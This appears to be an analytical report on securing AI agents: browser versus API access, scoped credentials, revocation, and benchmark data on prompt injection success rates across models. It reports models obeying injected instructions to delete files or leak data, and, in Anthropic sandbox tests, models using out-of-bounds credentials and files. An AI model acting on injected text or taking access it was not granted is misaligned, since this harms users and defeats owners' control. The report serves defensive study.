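| Pages, with all her sessions | 6 | 32 | A payment from her bank account to a stranger | No, the requests appear as hers | Remove the agent from her browser |
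| Pages, on the restricted account | 2 | 11 | The supplier's invoices go to a stranger | Yes, under its own account | Suspend the account and stop sharing the calendar |
| Direct calls, with copies of her mail and calendar cookies | 2 | 12 | All her new mail goes to a stranger | No, the requests appear as hers | End both sessions at the services |
| Direct calls, with the scoped tokens | 2 | 6 | Private messages reach a stranger through a calendar invitation | Yes, if the services record which program holds each token | Revoke both tokens |
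| Direct calls, with the full API key | 2 | 12 | All her new mail goes to a stranger | Only if the services record the key and nothing else uses it | Delete the key |

The copied browser cookies and the full API key each allow 12 operations and have the same worst outcome. A separate browser signed in to only her mail and calendar would also allow 12, so replacing it with direct API calls would remove none of them. Moving the agent to the restricted account, however, would protect her bank account and the rest of her mail without changing how the agent works. The restricted account allows almost as many operations as the full API key, but its mail operations affect only one supplier's invoices.

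The interface still affects whether the agent can use any further credentials it finds. An agent in a browser can open a password-reset link in her mail, but the assistant with the scoped tokens has no tool to open it.

The interface also affects what the agent reads and what kinds of mistakes it makes. A direct call for one message returns much less outside text than a web page with comments and frames, although the message may still contain hostile instructions. An agent using a web page can press the wrong button, while one making direct calls can send the wrong identifier, as the agent at PocketOS did. The interface therefore affects how likely the agent is to make a harmful request, and the credential limits which of those requests the service will carry out.

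### Logs and withdrawing access

When an agent uses the user's session cookie, the service logs every request under the user's name. A restricted account or a delegated token can identify the agent instead. The log entry depends mainly on the credential, not on whether the agent clicks or makes direct calls.

Websites may eventually be able to identify agents that use pages too. South describes Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard that lets an agent sign its web requests so that a site can check who runs it and distinguish responsible agents from other automated traffic. If an agent used the user's session, the site could tell from the signature that an agent sent the request, but the agent could still do everything the session allows unless the site set a separate rule for agents.

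The interface makes more difference to the record a host can keep of what the agent did. Bechard and colleagues checked every request that could change data in more than 5,800 runs by agents that used APIs. They couldn't do the same for their browser agent, because in its record a click that submits a form looks the same as one that opens a menu. A host could fix this by recording the web requests that each click causes.

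She can easily remove an agent from her own browser and keep her sessions for her own use. But removing it doesn't revoke access for applications the agent has approved or disable cookies that someone has copied. To disable a copied cookie, she has to end the session at the service. Signing out normally does this, but some sites only delete the cookie from her browser, and the copy then works until the session expires.

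A scoped token is easier to revoke on its own, especially if the service lists each program that has access. But some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, so they may accept a revoked token until it expires. South adds that revoking one agent's access may not revoke tokens it has already passed to other agents. The white paper suggests capping the number of operations a credential can perform, which limits what an agent can do before the revocation takes effect.

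Deleting a shared API key breaks every program that uses it, so an owner who isn't sure what depends on the key may put off deleting it. Giving each agent its own key avoids this problem and makes the logs clearer, even if the service offers no narrower permissions.

### Why use a browser

The best reason to use a browser is that some tasks have no API. Peng listed 1,299 things that people can do in the 30 products. Official APIs fully covered 71.5 per cent, partly covered 16.5 per cent and did not cover the other 12.0 per cent. The gaps were largest in creative software, especially the video editor CapCut, and smaller in business software. If the user also wanted the invoice entered in QuickBooks Online or ERPNext, two accounting systems in the sample, an API would fully cover most of what she can do there. The percentages depend on how finely Peng divided the features and on one expert's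 reading of the documentation, though the scores and the evidence for them are public.

Some operations also depend on the browser session. ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user, and the browser agent in Bechard and colleagues' study could do this in two clicks. Agents that made direct calls found what looked like the right address and got a reply indicating success, but the switch never took effect because it depended on cookies they didn't have. These agents failed all ten of these tasks with every model, while the browser agents completed 95 per cent.

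Zhang and colleagues point out that people can also watch a browser agent's clicks and typing on the screen and step in, whereas API calls usually run in the background. In the invoice task, the user could see the agent open the wrong message before it created the event. This helps only if she is watching, and a fast agent may finish before she can react. A program that makes direct calls could also show her each request in plain words.

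A service's website sometimes has safeguards that its API lacks. Railway's website, for example, allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion that its API carried out at once. A website may also show a warning or the name of the item to be deleted. An agent can click through a warning, but a delay enforced by the service still gives the user time to undo the deletion. These safeguards vary by service, so an owner has to check which ones apply to the website and which to the API.

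### How often each kind of agent succeeds

Early browser agents were much less successful than agents that used APIs. *Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared them on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of shopping, map, discussion and code-hosting sites. Using GPT-4o, the browser agent completed 14.8 per cent of the tasks and the API agent 29.2 per cent. An agent that could use both completed 38.9 per cent. The API agent did best where the APIs were good. On GitLab, it completed 43.9 per cent of tasks and the browser agent 12.8 per cent. But 50 of the 100 tasks that Song and colleagues examined from the whole set couldn't be done through the APIs alone.

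Browser agents have since largely caught up. Bechard and colleagues compared three kinds of agent on 729 tasks in ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext. One used a browser, one wrote its own API requests from a terminal, and one used ready-made tools through the Model Context Protocol. The table gives the share of tasks completed and the average cost per task.

| Model | Browser | API requests from a terminal | Ready-made tools |
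|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2% ($3.29) | 72.7% ($0.56) | 32.9% ($0.51) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9% ($3.97) | 78.7% ($1.22) | 39.2% ($0.58) |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 73.4% ($0.43) | 73.5% ($0.19) | 38.8% ($0.23) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9% ($0.69) | 77.5% ($0.09) | 37.1% ($0.11) |

With three of the four models, the browser and terminal agents scored within about a point of each other, but the browser agents cost roughly two to six times as much. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the terminal agent did clearly better and cost about an eighth as much. Terminal agents did better at filling in complicated records, and browser agents did better when one click replaced several requests. The researchers work for ServiceNow, whose product supplied 330 of the tasks. Most tasks were short and involved only one system.

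The ready-made tools did badly mainly because 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks had no suitable tool. When a single tool that could send any request to the platform's API replaced them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.5 per cent of all tasks at $0.15 each, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 79.2 per cent at $0.25.

Results from other comparisons differ on which interface is better. In *MCPWorld* (2025), agents completed 70.65 per cent of tasks using only the graphical interface, 53.23 per cent using only Model Context Protocol tools, and 75.12 per cent using both. In *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025), which included many product searches, the agent that browsed pages scored about 9 points lower on average than agents that used APIs or a searchable index of the sites' content. The scores measured both how many correct answers an agent found and how many of its answers were correct. The quality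 of the tools or APIs probably explains part of the difference, as it did in the studies by Song and by Bechard and their colleagues.

These studies compare interfaces, so they don't measure how much a narrow credential reduces an agent's success. Bechard and colleagues recommend limited accounts but didn't test them. Their result with the single general tool suggests that an owner shouldn't rely on a short list of tools for safety, because a short list can make an agent much less useful and still leave it a way around the limit. The owner could instead give the agent a general tool for sending requests and restrict what those requests can do through the credential.

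Bechard and colleagues also recommend using APIs by default and a browser only for tasks that need one. With Claude Opus 4.6, an agent with both interfaces completed 81.4 per cent of the tasks, slightly more than with either alone, but with Claude Sonnet 4.6 there was no improvement. An agent with both interfaces has the authority of both credentials. If the invoice assistant has two narrow tokens but can fall back on the user's signed-in browser, it can still reach all six sites and perform all 32 operations. Signing the fallback browser in to the restricted account would let the agent keep using a browser without giving it access to her bank.

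## Does breadth of access or the quality of the model determine the harm?

Some writers on agent security argue that the damage an agent can do depends more on its access than on its model. Jarmak writes that "Blast radius follows from effective capabilities", where blast radius means the damage one failure can cause. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, makes a stronger claim about tests in which hostile text failed to hijack a coding agent. It says the model behaved no differently there than elsewhere, and the agent was safe because it had few harmful actions available.

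If this is right, an owner should put her effort into narrowing access, and her choice of model matters much less.

### The argument and its premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent does harm only through an action that some program or service carries out.
2. Programs and services carry out only the actions within the agent's effective authority.
3. No model is certain to choose well every time.
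4. Therefore the agent's effective authority sets a ceiling on the harm it can do, and the owner can't count on the model to keep the harm below that ceiling.

Premise 1 is nearly true. A model's choice to delete a file doesn't affect the file until some software deletes it. But a user can also be harmed by acting on an agent's answer, such as the advice to approve access in Hossen's experiment. Even an agent without tools can tell someone the wrong dose of a medicine. Narrower access does not reduce this kind of harm, so the argument covers only what the agent does directly.

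Premise 2 is true by definition if the owner has worked out the effective authority completely, but doing so is difficult. An owner who counts only the authority she meant to grant will underestimate the ceiling, as PocketOS did.

The best evidence for premise 3 comes from tests of how often attacks succeed. Anthropic reported that about 1 per cent of attacks succeeded against one of its models, but added that "No browser agent is immune to prompt injection", a line WorkOS quotes with approval.

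Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) also prove in *SoK* that no procedure can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever take a forbidden action. They imagine an agent instructed to run another program and delete everything if that program ever finishes. A method that could always predict what such an agent will do could also predict whether any given program finishes, and computer scientists have long known that no general method can do that. The theorem concerns all possible agents, so it doesn't rule out verifying a particular one.

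A service can refuse every deletion requested with a read-only token without predicting whether the agent will request one. The theorem therefore doesn't support Shi and colleagues' further conclusion that fixed permissions fail. If anything, it is a reason to limit access, because limits work without a prediction.

The conclusion follows from the premises, with the qualifications about advice and about counting, but it concerns only the maximum possible harm. A careful bank clerk and a thief with a copy of her keys could do the same maximum harm, but the bank should expect to lose far more to the thief.

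### The worst case and the expected loss

The worst case is the greatest damage that any permitted action could do. The expected loss is the average damage per task if the agent did the same kind of task many times. Let A be the set of harmful actions that the agent's access permits, p(a) the probability that it takes action a during a task, and d(a) the damage that follows. Then

worst case = the largest d(a) for any a in A

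expected loss = Σ p(a) · d(a), added up over every a in A

Narrowing the agent's access removes actions from A. This can lower both the expected loss and the worst case, although an agent that can't take one action may try another. A better model lowers the probabilities of harmful actions but leaves A unchanged, so it reduces the expected loss but not the worst case. The owner can also limit harm without changing the access or the model, since a backup or a delay before deletion lowers d(a).

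Suppose one model fails in 1 per cent of tasks and another in 10 per cent, and each failure costs everything at stake. The expected loss per task is then:

| | $100,000 at stake | $500 at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Model that fails in 1% of tasks | $1,000 | $5 |
| Model that fails in 10% of tasks | $10,000 | $50 |

The expected loss is $1,000 for the better model with broad access and $50 for the worse model with narrow access. Access matters more than model quality here because the amounts at stake differ by a factor of 200 and the failure rates by a factor of only 10. With broad access, the better model would have to fail less than once in 2,000 tasks to bring the expected loss below $50.

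With equal access, the worse model's expected loss is ten times the better model's in either column. Narrowing the worse model's access doesn't always make up for this difference. If the agent's job is to pay suppliers, the narrowest access that still works might put $50,000 at stake. The worse model's expected loss would then be $5,000, five times that of the better model with access to the full $100,000.

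Most agents can do several harmful things with different probabilities. The following figures are invented for the invoice assistant in a signed-in browser:

| Harmful action | Chance per task | Damage | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters the wrong due date | 2% | $50 | $1 |
| Sends private messages to a stranger | 0.1% | $20,000 | $20 |
| Pays a stranger from the user's bank account | 0.01% | $100,000 | $10 |
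| Total | | | $31 |

A model that halved every probability would reduce the total to $15.50 but leave the worst case at $100,000. If the agent instead used a dedicated account that received only this supplier's invoices, it would have no private messages to send and no bank session. The total would fall to about $1, and the worst case to little more than the cost of a missed payment date. The remaining $1 is there because the agent has to enter a date to do the job, and only a better model or someone checking the date can reduce it.

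Expected loss is a sensible measure for a company that runs thousands of tasks and can absorb an occasional failure, but a poor one for someone whom a single loss would ruin, even if the average looks small. It also depends on probabilities that few owners can estimate. The worst case is easier to work out, because an owner can list what her agent can do without knowing how likely it is to do it.

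### How a small failure rate adds up

A 1 per cent failure rate sounds low, but an attacker can try more than once. If an agent falls for each attack with probability p, and the attacks are independent, the chance that it falls for at least one of n attacks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 per cent and 200 attacks, this is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent.

| Chance of failure per attack | 10 attacks | 50 attacks | 200 attacks |
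|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

The relevant number is how often the agent reads hostile text, not how many tasks it does. A private mailbox may receive very few hostile messages in a year, but an agent that answers a company's public support address could receive 200 quickly, since anyone can write to that address.

In real tests, the success rate grows more slowly than it would if attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6 per cent with ten attempts and 63 per cent with 100. The formula for independent attempts would give 38 and 99 per cent.

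VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 when the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface. A single attack attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time. If the attempts were independent, about eight would have been enough to reach that rate. Attacks probably succeed quickly in some situations and keep failing in others, however often the attacker tries.

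The formula therefore tends to overstate the danger of repeated attacks, but the measured rates are still worrying. An owner whose agent reads a lot of text from strangers should plan for at least one attack to succeed, and the harm it does will depend on the agent's access.

### The same requests under broad and scoped credentials

Tests of agents often report only whether an attack succeeded, so a low success rate may mean that the model resisted the attack or that the service refused the request. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) measures the model's choice and the service's response separately. It defines compromise as the model choosing an action outside its user's task, and harmful execution as the service then carrying out that action.

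The experiment compares credentials in four steps:

1. The user gives the model a task, such as summarising the file `report.txt`, and the model fetches the file.
2. The text that comes back includes an instruction to delete the file. The model reads it and chooses its next request.
3. The test software records that request exactly.
4. The software submits the recorded request to the service with each kind of credential in turn, and restores the service to the same state before each attempt.

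The recording matters because a model may respond differently each time it reads the same text. If each credential were tested in a separate run, the model might attempt a deletion with the broad credential and a harmless read with the narrow one. The narrow credential would then look safer by chance.

The broad token had no limit on operations or objects, while the scoped token allowed only those the task needed. Two other versions enforced the same limits as the scoped token. One added DPoP, which binds a token to its holder's key, and the other added a separate program that decides whether to allow each request. Both gave the same result as the plain scoped token.

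Hagverdiyev wrote 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments, and ran each ten times on five small models. After reading the hostile text, the models made 6,374 valid decisions:

| Model | Valid decisions | Choices outside the task | Executed with the broad token | Executed with a scoped token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,280 | 636 | 454 (35.5%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,280 | 522 | 484 (37.8%) | 0 |
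| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,267 | 629 | 465 (36.7%) | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,277 | 154 | 133 (10.4%) | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,270 | 113 | 113 (8.9%) | 0 |
| Total | 6,374 | 2,054 | 1,649 (25.9%) | 0 |

The models made 2,054 choices outside the task. The service executed 1,649 of these with the broad token and none with the scoped ones. The other 405 failed even with the broad token, for example because the model named a calendar that didn't exist, so they don't count as actions the scoped tokens blocked.

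The study's design nearly guarantees the zeros. For each task, Hagverdiyev supplied one list of permitted operations and objects. A choice counted as outside the task if it wasn't on the list, and the scoped token permitted only what was on it. The service therefore had to refuse every choice that counted as compromise, unless its software had a bug. Hagverdiyev calls the result "expected" and says the zero itself isn't the study's contribution.

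The experiment also did not test for harm from actions within the scope. The scoring covered only the operation and the object, so it would not detect a payment of the wrong amount to a permitted payee. In an earlier pilot, an agent made the same legitimate payment twice, and the scope allowed both.

The scoped tokens didn't detectably obstruct the work in the study. The service never refused a request that the task permitted. After a refusal, the models continued safely in 54 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the kind of token, meaning that they either made a permitted request that succeeded or called no tool. Hagverdiyev didn't check whether the final answers were correct.

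A small extension used six tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking and office tasks. Attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with broad access and 0 of 24 with scoped access. The agent completed its task in only 5 of the broad-access runs and 6 of the scoped-access runs, which is too few to show whether scoped access reduces task completion.

The table also contains evidence that the model matters. All five models had the same broad token, but their rates of harmful execution ranged from 8.9 to 37.8 per cent. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the largest model had the highest rate and Qwen3, with about half as many parameters, had the lowest.

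Hagverdiyev also tested two newer models that companies run on their own servers, GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3. After reading hostile text, GPT-5.6 Luna made 253 valid decisions and Muse Spark 1.3 made 234, none of them outside the task. With these models, the broad token would have done no more harm than the scoped one.

A better model thus removed the harm in this test as completely as a narrower token did, but the token gives a stronger guarantee. It prevents the harm whatever the attacker writes, provided that the service checks each request correctly. The result for the newer models may not hold against stronger attacks, because Hagverdiyev tested them only with short, fixed instructions, such as an order to delete a file.

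### What better models change

Other tests use stronger attacks and show large differences between models. One of the most recent, *FrontierBreach* from the security company PromptArmor, adds attacks to long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The tasks aren't limited to browsers. The attacks are based on ones PromptArmor has found in real products, and they count as successful if they achieve an aim such as stealing data or installing ransomware. Attack success rates in November 2026 ranged from 2.4 per cent against Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4 per cent against Grok 4.5.

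For tests of agents that operate a screen, the main figures come from Anthropic. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on one of the company's system cards (the reports that developers publish with new models), gives results for Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers a later card. Each row below compares two models on the same test:

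| Test | Weaker result | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer, one attempt (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 4.6: 17.8% | Claude Mythos Preview: 0.43% |
| General injection test, 15 attempts (Gray Swan) | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Claude Opus 5: 2.0% |
| Browser agent without safeguards (Anthropic) | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 13.8% | Claude Opus 4.5: 8.0% |
| Office tasks (PromptArmor) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 33.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 7.6% |
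| Office tasks (PromptArmor) | Grok 4.5: 91.4% | Grok 4.7: 33.3% |

The improvements range from less than twofold to about fortyfold. An owner who replaced Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview without changing the agent's access could reasonably expect far fewer successful attacks. The rates can't be compared across rows because each test uses its own attacks and definition of success.

Browser agents have quickly become harder to hijack. VentureBeat reports that attackers hijacked a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 in about 31 per cent of tests before safeguards were applied. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in Anthropic's own tests, which covered 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 also reports that the largest gains in its agent safety tests were in resistance to prompt injection, across browsers, coding and computer use.

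A model can score zero in 129 scenarios even if its true rate is above zero. If 2.3 per cent of such attacks succeeded and the scenarios were independent, it would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of scoring zero. The choice of attacks matters even more than the sample size. In PromptArmor's tests, attacks on the same model, Opus 5, succeeded 10 per cent of the time.

OpenAI's figures show a similar gap. According to Tabbit's *OpenAI system card*, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 1.000 for resisting injection through connectors and 0.910 for search and function calls, but a third of PromptArmor's attacks on it succeeded. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from finding ones that work, while developers benefit from reporting low attack success rates. The gap may also come from the tasks, since PromptArmor's are longer and give an attacker more opportunities.

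Safeguards around the model account for some of the progress. In browser tests that Anthropic published in November 2025, an adaptive attacker made 100 attempts in each environment. Without Anthropic's improved safeguards, the attack success rate was 8.0 per cent for Opus 4.5 and 13.8 per cent for the older, weaker Sonnet 4. With them, Sonnet 4's rate was 2.0 per cent, lower than that of Opus 4.5 without them. A useful comparison of agents therefore covers the whole product, not only the model.

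These results also count against WorkOS's strong claim. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment, while 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded when the model operated a graphical interface. The contrast shows that the setting matters, but not that the number of available actions explains the difference, because the model may also find hostile text easier to recognise in code than on a screen. Even in a coding environment, an adaptive attacker succeeded against the later Opus 4.8 in 7.03 per cent of single attempts, and in 2.09 per cent with safeguards. In the computer-use test, where the setting stayed the same, replacing the model cut the success rate by a factor of about 40.

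Injection rates measure only what happens under attack. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data security products, and a collection of cases can't show how often such damage happens. But these cases show that an agent could resist every injection and still cause harm by mistake, so a low injection rate alone doesn't make a model safe to use.

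### Harm within a narrow grant

Limiting an agent's access does little to prevent harm when the harmful action is one that the task requires. An agent that runs a company's payroll has to be able to pay the staff. If the monthly payroll is $80,000, the owner can't reduce the maximum possible loss far below $80,000 and still let the agent do the job. The owner can restrict payments to existing employees and cap each one, but the agent could still pay those employees the wrong amounts. With those limits in place, the loss depends on how well the model does the work and on who checks it.

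Read access is also hard to limit. Shi and colleagues point out that an agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links. Both uses require the same operation on the same mailbox, so a scope that allows one allows the other. An agent with two narrow tokens can also use them together to leak what it reads, as with the private document and the public forum.

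Shi and colleagues propose that an agent's permissions should change with how far its recent behaviour and reading can be trusted. Their rule allows an action if

(T_B × T_I) / R ≥ θ

T_B is the trust in the information the agent is relying on, T_I the trust in its plan, R the risk of the action and θ a safety threshold. Suppose that forwarding an invoice has a risk of 0.4. If the agent has read only the user's own notes, both trust values might be 0.9, which makes the ratio T_B × T_I / R about 2. If it then reads an email from an unknown sender, T_B might fall to 0.3 and the ratio to about 0.7. With θ set to 1, the system would allow the forwarding before the agent reads the email and refuse it afterward. For ratios in a middle range, it would ask the user.

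This rule would let an agent use a permission while it is working from reliable information and revoke the permission after the agent reads something suspicious. Choosing the trust values is difficult. A well-forged invoice that appears to come from the usual supplier might receive a high value, even though this kind of message is the most likely to cause trouble. The rule also doesn't prevent mistakes in reading a trustworthy document, such as misreading a date.

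The objection is correct that access limits can't remove all the harm, but they are still useful for such tasks. The payroll agent doesn't need to read the chief executive's mail or delete the accounts. Taking those abilities away removes several risks, though the risk of wrong payments stays the same.

### Access that nobody granted

The argument also depends on an agent's access being fixed before the model starts work. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes tests that Anthropic ran on its models in a deliberately weakened environment. The share of scenarios in which a model used credentials or files that were out of bounds ranged from 3.1 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.2 to 39 per cent for the earlier Claude Mythos 5. Most of the scenarios had no other solution, so these rates don't predict how often models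 would do this in ordinary work.

If a model can gain access that its owner didn't grant, two agents with identical credentials can have different ceilings. Premise 2 is still true, because services carry out only what the agent has obtained authority for. But that authority depends partly on the model, so access and model quality are no longer separate causes. The owner also can't work out the ceiling from her list of credentials, because she would have to know every flaw the model might find.

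Greater ability can therefore raise or lower the expected loss. A more capable model may be less likely to follow a hostile instruction or misread an invoice, which lowers the probability of each harmful action. But it may also be able to reach more when it does go wrong, which adds harmful actions to the sum. Training affects whether a model uses that ability, and the difference between the two Mythos models suggests that developers can reduce this behaviour considerably.

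Narrow access still helps against a capable model, because it leaves fewer places to start from. Some measures also limit the possible loss however skilled the model is. If the owner keeps only $500 in the account her agent uses, and the bank allows no overdraft, requests to that account can't lose her more than $500. A backup in a separate system, under credentials the agent can't reach, similarly limits how much data she can lose. Neither measure protects her other accounts if the model can reach them.

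### Which form of the claim survives

Breadth of access alone does not determine how much harm an agent causes; the quality of the model also matters. Hagverdiyev tested five models with the same access, and the rates at which they caused harm differed more than fourfold. The differences in other tests are even larger.

A weaker version of the claim still holds. An agent's effective authority, including any access it can find or gain during the task, limits the harm it can do directly. The quality of its model and safeguards largely determines how often it causes harm within that limit. Some tasks require so much authority that the limit is still high.

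Whether access or the model affects the expected loss more depends on how much each varies between the options. An owner choosing between a read-only token for one calendar and her whole signed-in browser will usually reduce the expected loss more by choosing the token than by switching to any other model. If two agents have the same narrow access, most of the remaining difference in expected loss comes from the model, its safeguards and the checks on its work.

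The two choices can also affect each other. An owner who sees a new model make fewer mistakes may give it more to do. If the failure rate falls from 10 to 1 per cent and she raises the amount at stake from $500 to $100,000, her expected loss per task rises from $50 to $1,000.
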